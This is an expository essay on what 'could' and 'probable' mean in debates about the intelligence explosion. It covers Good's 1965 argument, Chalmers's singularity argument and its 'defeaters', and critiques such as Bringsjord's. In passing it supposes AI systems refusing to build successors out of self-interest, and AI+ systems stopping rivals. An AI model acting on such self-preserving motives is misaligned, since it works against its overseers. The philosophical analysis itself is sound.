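# Possibility and Probability in Debates about the Intelligence Explosion

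## The intelligence explosion claim and the different meanings of "could"

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines that design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good set out the standard argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Later writers often call such an explosion the singularity, though some use that word for any technological change fast enough to make the future unpredictable. For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, and academic philosophers largely ignored it until about 2010.

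Much of the dispute depends on what "could" means. Someone who says that a machine could design a better machine may mean that the idea is coherent, that the laws of nature allow it, that engineers have the means to do it, or that nobody has shown it to be impossible. A listener may take any of these claims as a prediction that a machine will do so.

### Good's argument and Good's forecast

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then argues as follows.

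1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of human beings.
2. An ultraintelligent machine therefore surpasses human beings at designing machines, and could design a better machine than any human being could.
3. Human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design one better than itself.
4. The second machine is more intelligent than the first, so it could improve on the best design within the first machine's reach, and its own design is one of those. The same goes for the third machine, and so on. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

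Good's version is two sentences long and leaves the third step and most of the fourth unstated. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out these steps. He also added the condition that each machine in the sequence of ever more intelligent machines does what it is capable of, since a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good had seen this problem. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, and he replies that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers handled the exception more formally, with the clause "absent defeaters" in a three-premise argument.

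The argument describes what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed, and none of its steps implies that anyone will build one. Similarly, an engineer can define a bridge from Ireland to Canada and calculate how much traffic it would carry without expecting anyone to build it.

Good judged it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that an intelligence explosion would follow. He made this judgment separately from the argument, some forty-five pages later in the paper's conclusions, and presented it, like his other conclusions, as primarily his own opinion.

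The century ended without such a machine. This is some evidence that Good underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but it does not prove his estimate wrong, since an event that is more likely than not can still fail to happen. The conditional is unaffected, because refuting it would require finding a fault in one of the steps, or building an ultraintelligent machine and seeing no explosion follow. The second test was still impossible in 2000.

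### Six senses of one sentence

Something is *conceivable* if a person can imagine or describe it without an evident contradiction. This is a low bar. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2007), in *The Epistemology of Modality*, point out that people whose imagination is unrestricted can also imagine impossible things, such as transparent iron or water without hydrogen. Ignorance also makes things easier to conceive. PhilPapers' *Conceivability, Imagination, and Possibility* gives the example of people who did not yet know the composition of water and so could find it possible for water to be something other than H2O. People had conceived of machines that design better machines long before 1965. Chalmers finds an antecedent in John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution".

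Something is *logically possible* if it involves no contradiction, whatever the laws of nature allow, and *physically possible* if it is compatible with the laws of nature. (Many philosophers place metaphysical possibility between these two, but little in this debate depends on it.) Chalmers illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that a machine needs two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor does the same at its own speed. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, which adds up to 4 years. Within that time there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. The process is logically possible because the arithmetic is consistent, but it cannot go on for ever if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if energy is merely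 finite. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so those limits do not rule out a long but finite run of improvements.

*Technically feasible* means that people or their machines could build the thing with resources they could obtain in the period under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built planes that fast. No law of nature prevents such a trip. Feasibility depends on money as much as knowledge. Good estimated that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a hundred million pounds, which was then well under one per cent of that sum. By his own figures, that route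 was possible in principle but not technically feasible.

In the fifth sense, a claim is *epistemically possible* if our knowledge does not rule it out. The same claim can therefore be possible for one person and impossible for someone better informed, and it can stop being possible as people learn more. This is usually the sense of "might" and "for all we know". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* includes a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking about a salvage crew looking for a sunken ship. The mate consults an old log, miscalculates and announces that the wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody on board knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log shows that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking holds that the mate said something false. If he is right, evidence that people already have but have not examined properly could also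 show that the claim "nothing rules out an intelligence explosion" is false.

Finally, *probability*, also called credence, is the degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes this evidential concept from a person's actual confidence and from physical chances, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay. Good's "more probable than not" cannot be a frequency, because there were no earlier ultraintelligent machines to count. In the ordinary sense, a claim is probable when its probability is above one half.

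The sentence "a machine could design a better machine" can therefore express six different claims, and a different kind of evidence is relevant to each. "Better" here means more intelligent than the machine that designed it.

| Sense | What the sentence then means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | We can describe a machine designing a better one and notice no contradiction | A coherent story |
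| Logically possible | The description contains no contradiction, noticed or hidden | A consistent mathematical model, or any real case |
| Physically possible | The laws of nature permit a machine to do this | An argument from physics that there is room above the designer's level, or any real case |
| Technically feasible | People or their machines could bring it about with means they could obtain in the period | A working prototype, or a costed plan with no unsolved step |
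| Epistemically possible | Nothing we know rules out that a machine will do this | A careful search for contrary evidence that finds none |
| Probable | The evidence favours its happening over its not happening | Trends, track records, and arguments weighed against their rivals |

### Which senses follow from which

Whatever is technically feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. Mallozzi and colleagues picture these kinds of possibility as nested regions, with the practical inside the physical and the physical inside the logical. The inferences don't hold in reverse. A proof that self-improving machines involve no contradiction would not show that physics permits them or that any laboratory could afford them. Something feasible may also never happen. For example, nobody landed on the Moon in 1975, although people had the rockets and the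 experience to do it.

Conceivability is hard to place among these meanings of "could". A person may conceive of something that contains a hidden contradiction, and a consistent state of affairs may be too complicated for anyone to imagine. Philosophers disagree about whether conceivability ever guarantees possibility or is only a guide to it. Some participants in the debate about machines distinguish sharply between the two. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield accepts that hypothetically replacing a brain's neurons is conceptually plausible but dismisses the idea as meaningless in reality.

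Epistemic possibility is independent of the other kinds. Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has not been proved or disproved, so its truth and its falsity are both epistemically possible. But most philosophers hold that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, which makes one of the two impossible. Conversely, it is logically and physically possible that no human beings ever existed, but every reader can rule it out. So showing that an intelligence explosion is epistemically possible does not show that it is possible in any other sense, and showing that physics permits one does not show that it is compatible with everything else we know.

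None of these senses fixes a probability. An event with a positive probability can happen, but whether everything that can happen has a positive probability is disputed. A dart has to land on some exact point of the board, yet in the standard mathematics each single point has probability zero. Even if everything possible does have a positive probability, we know only that the figure is above zero, so it might be one in a billion or 99%. We can use the axioms of probability to calculate further probabilities from those we already have, but apart from trivial cases the axioms do not determine the starting values. According to Gizmodo, Good disbelieved in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, so that new evidence could still change his mind. That is a reason to avoid zero, but it does not determine which small number to choose.

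On one account of epistemic possibility, a claim is possible for someone when its probability, given what that person knows, reaches some threshold. "It might happen" would then imply a minimum probability. But the account does not specify the threshold, which may be very low.

In conversation, however, "might" often implies more than this. Some philosophers hold that almost any claim about the world is epistemically possible in the strict sense, because our evidence hardly ever rules anything out with complete certainty. On their view, it would be odd to mention such a possibility for no reason, so a speaker who mentions one suggests that there are serious grounds for it. Someone who says "machines might soon design better machines" can therefore assert almost nothing, yet leave the audience believing that there are such grounds, without offering any evidence of them. The philosopher Luciano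 Floridi later used examples of this kind of "could" to object to talk of the singularity.

### Probability on a condition

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A assuming B is true. When P(B) is above zero, it equals P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). For example, rain tomorrow may be unlikely overall but very likely given dark clouds in the morning.

This makes it possible to say exactly how Good's argument and his forecast are related. Let M stand for the building of an ultraintelligent machine by the year 2000, and E for an intelligence explosion that follows from it. The argument concerns P(E | M), which Good must have put close to 1, since he used the word "unquestionably". The forecast concerns both events together:

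P(M and E) = P(M) × P(E | M)

For the product to exceed one half, each factor has to exceed one half. With P(E | M) at 0.99, Good needed P(M) to be a little above 0.505, and nearly all the risk of error in his forecast came from P(M). A reader in 1965 might have found the argument convincing and set P(E | M) at 0.9, but thought the machine very hard to build and set P(M) at 0.01. This reader would agree with Good about almost everything in the two famous sentences, yet forecast a probability of only 0.009.

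Good also made a smaller conditional claim. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. This is a probability for the step from human-level to far greater intelligence, and it does not cover how likely human-level machines are.

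### Five questions

Most claims about the intelligence explosion answer one of five questions: whether it can happen, whether it will, when, how fast, and what should be done about it. Good's paper touches on all of them. His argument and his remarks on neurons and costs concern whether it can happen. His answer to whether it will is "more probable than not", and his answer to when is "within the twentieth century". Whether and when are easy to confuse because a forecast is of little use without a date, but they are separate questions. A person can be almost sure that the machine will be built and have no idea in which decade. Moving the deadline from 2000 to 2100 may also change P(M) a great deal but P(E | M) hardly at all.

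Good is vague about speed. "Explosion" suggests something sudden, yet the reluctant machine in his reply improves itself gradually. Chalmers separates when human-level machines arrive from how quickly intelligence grows afterwards. In his version, human-level machines arrive within centuries, and each of the two further steps, first to greater-than-human and then to far-greater-than-human intelligence, takes no more than decades. It is consistent to expect rapid growth after a late arrival, or slow growth after an early one.

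People who agree on one answer may also rely on quite different evidence for it. In his introduction to a journal issue of replies to Chalmers, Awret reports that the economist Robin Hanson accepts all of Chalmers's premises but bases the expectation that human-level machines are near more on long-run economic trends than on Good's argument. In the same issue, the philosopher Barry Dainton regards the singularity as certainly not out of the question, while the computer scientist Marcus Hutter believes it is near. These views are compatible, since Dainton is addressing whether the singularity can be ruled out and Hutter is addressing when it will happen.

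What to do depends on values as well as probabilities. Good opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is a reason to hurry. A few pages later he values the machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but adds that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant. He also says it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Two people could accept every probability in Good's paper and still disagree about whether to build the machine, if one thought its value was probably positive and the other thought it was probably negative.

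## What arguments about possibility can and cannot show

In IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special report on the singularity, the psychologist Steven Pinker remarked that being able to visualise a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. In *Singular Simplicity*, published in the same report, Nordmann (2008) complained that the idea of a singularity is so bold that people set aside their disbelief.

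A picture of the future leaves out most of the details, and there may be an obstacle in one of them. For centuries inventors drew wheels that would supposedly turn forever under the pull of shifting weights. The drawings were easy to follow, but the conservation of energy makes such machines impossible. A story about machines that design better machines is no better as evidence on its own. Pinker's remark has less force against arguments that start from something real, such as Chalmers's two arguments from the human brain and from evolution. Both support the first of his three premises, that there will be AI, meaning an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human.

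### Copying a brain

Chalmers uses "emulate" to mean simulating a system's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce the approximate patterns of its behaviour. His emulation argument is as follows.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long (within centuries).
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using that capacity.

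A machine here is any complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The main reason for accepting the first premise is that every other organ of the body appears to be one. Pinker (2015) similarly writes in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that we can explain the brain's cognitive feats in physical terms, so his remark in IEEE Spectrum should not be read as a denial that machines can think. The premise would be false if nonphysical processes affected the brain and nobody could reproduce them. Chalmers sees little evidence for such processes but does not regard the matter as settled.

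The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise on the grounds that a system might copy a brain's behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. His conclusion therefore leaves open whether the system understands anything, but a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

The second premise uses "could" in two senses. It implies that physics permits a computer to simulate a brain closely enough, and also that people will have the means to do it within centuries. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky challenged both claims. According to Awret, he denied that anyone can simulate the smallest physical processes arbitrarily closely. He also suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered in 2012 with rough time estimates that he admitted "are not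 science". He thought that by the end of this century people would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allowed a second century for whatever remains of the structure inside neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

More time helps if the difficulty is the amount of detail, but not if exact simulation is impossible in principle. Even then, the argument may not need an exact simulation, since an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Plotnitsky would have to show that the brain's intelligence depends on details that no approximation can capture.

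Even if sound, the emulation argument shows only that machines could reach human-level intelligence. A perfect copy of an average brain is only as intelligent as an average brain, and Chalmers points out that beyond a certain point, better emulation does not produce more intelligent systems. Copies that ran on fast hardware or worked in large groups might speed up the search for another way to produce such systems, but the search could succeed only if there is one.

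### Repeating what evolution did

The evolutionary argument has a single premise about the past and a conditional about engineers.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using their capacity to produce it.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people mastered it. The comparison supports the physical possibility of machine intelligence better than it supports any prediction of when people might build it, since people watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

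One way engineers could try to repeat evolution's success is to run an evolutionary process on computers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power this would take by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), they have 10²⁴ in total. Multiplying by ten to cover other animals gives 10²⁵. A realistic model of one neuron needs about 1.2 million operations per second, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take roughly 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neuron model is.

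When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed about 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate adds about fifteen factors of ten, which barely reaches the bottom of the range estimated for replicating evolution. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom cannot tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and they doubt the reduction would be enough.

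The other option is to treat evolution as evidence that the problem is not extremely hard, and to expect engineers to solve it by their own method. This avoids the computation the first option needs, but it requires confidence in engineers, which has to rest on evidence other than evolution. Both options also assume that human-level intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

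### The observer-selection objection

Shulman and Bostrom test that assumption with two hypotheses. On *Non-hard Intelligence*, human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. On *Hard Intelligence*, it requires extraordinary luck and develops on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. On either hypothesis, everyone who evolved and asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Similarly, a journalist who interviews only lottery winners will find that all of them won, whatever the odds were. Our own existence may therefore be no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

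Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from your own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should treat yourself as if someone had picked you at random out of a group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence also favours, other things equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist.

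Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1000 if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA alone, this was certain given heads and had a probability of 1/100 given tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101. Under SIA, your existence already favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Being in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

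Applied to evolution, SIA strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, because far more observers like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily. Under SIA, someone who began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses should end up considering Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Some philosophers object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little observation. SIA similarly implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one.

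Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we have to look for evidence that observer selection cannot explain. Observer selection guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, along the line that led to us. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses also have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants developed similar abilities separately. This counts against the idea that such abilities are extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. It does not show whether nervous systems themselves, which evolved only once, required extraordinary luck, or whether a brain like an octopus's could evolve further to the human level.

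The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Hanson imagined people who have one hour to open a set of locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours opens about as quickly as one that normally takes a million years, because both had to open within the hour. But the time left over tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another billion. If evolution had needed many improbable steps, we would expect much less time to be left. With seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

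Intelligence arrived late in the Earth's habitable period, which would be odd if it usually appeared quickly, so the timing is also evidence against very easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. The argument has strong support under the self-indication assumption (SIA) and mixed, perhaps moderate, support under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

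Chalmers has some sympathy with SIA and accepts the evidence from octopuses, but he thought the doubts about complexity and observer selection were serious enough to make emulation his main argument and evolution a secondary one. This order is sensible because brains already exist, and however much luck evolution needed to produce the first one, that luck does not make it harder to copy.

### Bringsjord's attempt to prove impossibility

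The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to show that Chalmers's argument must fail. A successful proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible would reduce its probability to zero.

In Chalmers's account, the proof sorts systems by what they can compute. A system at level M2 can compute whatever a Turing machine can, which is anything an ordinary computer could compute with unlimited time and memory. A system at level M3 can solve problems that no Turing machine can. One problem beyond any Turing machine is determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The main argument concerns AI++, Chalmers's label for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

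1. Ordinary AI is at level M2.
2. A system at level M2 can never create a system at level M3.
3. AI++ would have to be at level M3.
4. Therefore no sequence of machines that starts with ordinary AI can reach AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

Chalmers rejects the third step, which he regards as an unstated assumption. If human beings are at level M2, that level includes mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human being is close to the top of that level, so AI++ could also be at M2.

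He also doubts the second step. The mathematics covers only a machine limited to its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, a machine at M2 might learn to manipulate them. Its instructions to laboratory equipment would be computable, yet the equipment could assemble a device at M3.

Bringsjord's secondary argument is that human beings are at M3 while the resources for making AI reach only M2, so AI can never match human beings. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to place human beings at M3. Bringsjord has elsewhere relied on an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas put forward in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) restates it as follows. Any sound theory of arithmetic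 whose axioms a computer could list has a true sentence that the theory cannot prove. If a human mind were equivalent to such a theory, there would be a true sentence that the mind could not prove. But human beings can recognise that the sentence is true, so the mind is not equivalent to any such theory. Chalmers thinks that arguments of this kind fail. One weakness is that recognising the sentence as true requires knowing that the theory is consistent, and perhaps nobody could know this about a theory complicated enough to match a whole human mind.

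The fourth reply grants that human beings are at M3. If they are natural systems, then their intelligence must depend on some natural process that no Turing machine can compute, and engineers might use the same process in an artificial system. Chalmers had already given this answer to Penrose, who attributes human thought to quantum processes in the brain. To rebut this reply, Bringsjord would have to argue that the process is not natural or that engineers can never use it, and neither claim follows from the limits of Turing machines.

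Ten years later, in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord makes a different criticism. He attributes predictions based on computer speed to "some kind of hardware fetish", because the hard part is finding out which processes the hardware should run. Chalmers agrees that software is the main bottleneck. This is a reason to distrust dates based on hardware trends, but it has no bearing on whether the right software can exist.

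Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that human-level AI is impossible because human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. If this is true, it rules out brain emulation. But artificial evolution and machine learning do not aim to model the brain, so the argument rules them out only if nothing except a model of such a system could be as intelligent.

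*Will AI Succeed?*, William Rapaport's draft of one side of a planned debate book with Bringsjord, places the burden of proof on those who claim that human-level AI is impossible. Rapaport holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that cognition is not computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is not computable. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence. This makes human-level AI epistemically possible, but not necessarily possible in any other sense.

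### Whether AI++ is possible

Human beings are proof that the laws of nature permit human-level intelligence, but there is no comparable example of AI++. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that a series of improvements might approach a limit, and in his reply Chalmers conceded that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. He thinks the answer may depend largely on how far intelligence can increase, and on whether a more intelligent designer can design correspondingly more intelligent systems.

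Chalmers says that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it. Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* quotes him making a similar point, that the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed occupy only the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds. The size of the space proves little by itself, since there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 and none of them is greater than 1. The point about evolution is stronger. As Shulman and Bostrom note, greater intelligence often requires an animal to use more energy or have a longer childhood, and natural selection may work against it for those reasons. These limits need not apply to machines.

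Speed might also substitute for better thinking. Chalmers describes a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if humans were already close to the limits of intelligence in other respects. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to do the whole project's work about 158 million times as fast. Whether anyone could build a machine that does this depends on hardware and on how much of the work had to wait for experiments.

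A parody shows why the wording of Good's argument cannot settle the matter. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested that the same reasoning might apply to teaching. A superteacher would be a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one. We may not know how to train a superteacher, and the capacity of the human brain may limit how much each generation of pupils can gain. Machine design may well be different, but anyone who thinks so has to explain the difference with facts about machines and teaching.

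We need evidence even to judge whether AI++ is possible. One person might be 95% confident that the laws of nature permit it and another only 60%, without either making a logical mistake.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's dismissal of "mere logical possibilities", as Chalmers reports it, concerns consciousness rather than the singularity. They disagree about whether there could be a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that lacks consciousness. Chalmers thinks that even the logical possibility of zombies would show a gap between physical facts and what we can infer about consciousness. According to Awret, Dennett set the singularity aside in his commentary to discuss consciousness. Chalmers found only one concrete objection to the singularity in the commentary, which is that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on human beings.

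### From a possibility proof to a probability

A proof that the laws of nature permit AI++ would refute the objection that it is physically impossible, but critics could still object that it is unlikely. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, takes this position in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he accepts that people might build superintelligent AIs within a century but considers this less likely than many people suppose.

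Let Q stand for the claim that AI++ is physically possible, and X for an intelligence explosion that reaches AI++ by some agreed date. X cannot happen unless Q is true, so

P(X) = P(Q) × P(X | Q)

Suppose two people both put P(Q) at 0.8. One thinks AI++ would be very hard to build even if possible, and puts P(X | Q) at 0.01. The other puts it at 0.5. Their probabilities for X are therefore 0.008 and 0.4. The proof raises P(Q) to 1 for both. If it contains no hint of how to build AI++, it gives them no reason to change P(X | Q), so their probabilities for X become 0.01 and 0.5. Each has risen by a quarter, and the second is still fifty times the first.

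## Chalmers's argument and its clause "absent defeaters"

In 2010 Chalmers argued that AI++ is possible and, further, that it will exist within centuries unless something stops people or machines from creating it. His critics disagreed about how much that exception weakens the claim.

### The three premises

Between AI and AI++ Chalmers places AI+, an artificial system more intelligent than the most intelligent human being. The argument then goes as follows.

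1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", so it allows an extra century or so. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious. By contrast, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later dropped), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Long periods make the conclusion easier to defend but hard to test, since nobody alive in 2010 will live past the deadline.

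Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise and supports it with the arguments from brain emulation and evolution. He calls the second the extension premise and supports it with the idea of an extendible method. A method of producing intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent ones. If an extendible method produces the first AI, people will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will produce AI+. Both steps follow from the definition, so the only open question is whether the method will be extendible.

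Not every method of creating intelligence is extendible, meaning that it can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observes that better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. He expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people have been able to improve almost every program ever written. If the first AI is a copy of a brain, he expects it to help people find an extendible method. McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the extension premise requires only a small, finite improvement. To reject it, an opponent would have to hold that humans are already at a limit of intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly our own level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible but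 does not rule them out.

The amplification premise, which leads from AI+ to AI++, restates Good's reasoning. Suppose that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, and that each system can create a successor that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same ratio. Then enough repetitions will produce AI++. This reasoning relies on the proportionality thesis, that a gain in a designer's intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

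Suppose each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator and AI++ has to be a hundred times as intelligent as a human. Reaching AI++ would then take 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. For all 49 to fit into thirty years, each would have to take a little over seven months. Chalmers supports "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than ours.

### What counts as a defeater

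A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that someone who is able to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He therefore divides defeaters into motivational and situational ones.

Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages. A nuclear war or an accident with nanotechnology might end technological progress before anyone builds AI, and AI systems might cause such a disaster themselves. Most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or some other resource. Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI+, and that these systems will probably find more.

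Motivational defeaters include lack of interest and deliberate prevention. People might decide that they do not want AI+, or governments might use laws, money or armies to stop anyone from building it. AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors, like the machine in Good's science fiction story. People might have designed them to refuse, or the systems might realise that a successor would be against their interests.

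Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he does not think they would be easy to bring about. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point Military Academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. One might also argue that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create better AI would make a singularity inevitable. Chalmers accepts this only if that system is the first AI+, since any that already exist may be able to stop it.

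Some obstacles to AI++ are not defeaters. Intelligence far above ours may be impossible, people may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each generation may gain less intelligence than the one before. Chalmers calls these structural obstacles. There might also be a correlation obstacle, if machines became ever better at programming without becoming better at science, diplomacy or anything else we care about.

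| What goes wrong | Example | Effect on Chalmers's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Structural obstacle | Each generation gains half as much as the last | An explosion fails even without a defeater, so the argument fails |
| Correlation obstacle | Programming ability explodes, but scientific ability does not | There is an explosion, but not in the abilities that make it important |
| Situational defeater | A nuclear war destroys the computer industry | None, because the conclusion allows for it |
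| Motivational defeater | Governments ban AI+ and enforce the ban | None, because the conclusion allows for it |

This distinction is easy to lose track of. Awret reports that McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck consider "structural defeaters" more likely than motivational ones. But Chalmers counts a structural problem as a reason to reject the argument, so McDermott and McCorduck disagree with him about more than which defeater is most likely.

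Resource shortages are harder to classify. Suppose that an AI+ knows how to design its successor, but the work requires a computer that costs more than the world produces in a year. If we say that the AI+ has the capacity but lacks the money, the shortage is a situational defeater and Chalmers's conclusion is unaffected. If we say that it lacks the capacity, the conclusion is false. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry but says that this does not matter much for his purposes. It does matter for testing the conclusion, because the more shortages we count as defeaters, the less the conclusion rules out.

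### Stronger than possibility, weaker than a forecast

Chalmers's conclusion, "absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long", is stronger than the claim that AI++ is possible. Suppose that the laws of nature permit AI++, but that designing it is so hard that generations of well-funded and determined people and machines fail. AI++ would then be possible, but his conclusion would be false. His conclusion also differs from a forecast that AI++ will exist. Suppose that he is right about what people and machines can do, but that a war destroys the world's technology first and AI++ is never built. The forecast would be wrong, but his conclusion could still be true, just as a doctor can be right that a patient would have recovered with treatment even though the patient refused it.

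Probabilities make the difference easier to see. Let S stand for the arrival of AI++ within Chalmers's period, and D for a defeater that prevents it throughout that period. Since S cannot happen if D does,

P(S) = P(S | no D) × P(no D)

Suppose someone is 95% confident that AI++ will arrive absent defeaters, and sees a 30% chance that there will be no defeater. That person should put the probability of AI++ at 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, or 28.5%. Someone else might share the 95% but see a 90% chance of no defeater, which gives 85.5%. Both are equally confident in Chalmers's conclusion, but only the second expects AI++. Anyone who overlooks the clause "absent defeaters" will think both put the probability of AI++ at 95%.

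Chalmers's credence that human-level AI will exist before 2100 is "somewhere over one-half", though he would be surprised to see it within three decades of 2010. He is cautious because many reasonable-looking predictions in the field had failed and because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He does not add "absent defeaters" to his credence, so it already takes into account the chance of a war or a ban. He is therefore committed to thinking it more likely than not that no defeater will prevent human-level AI before 2100.

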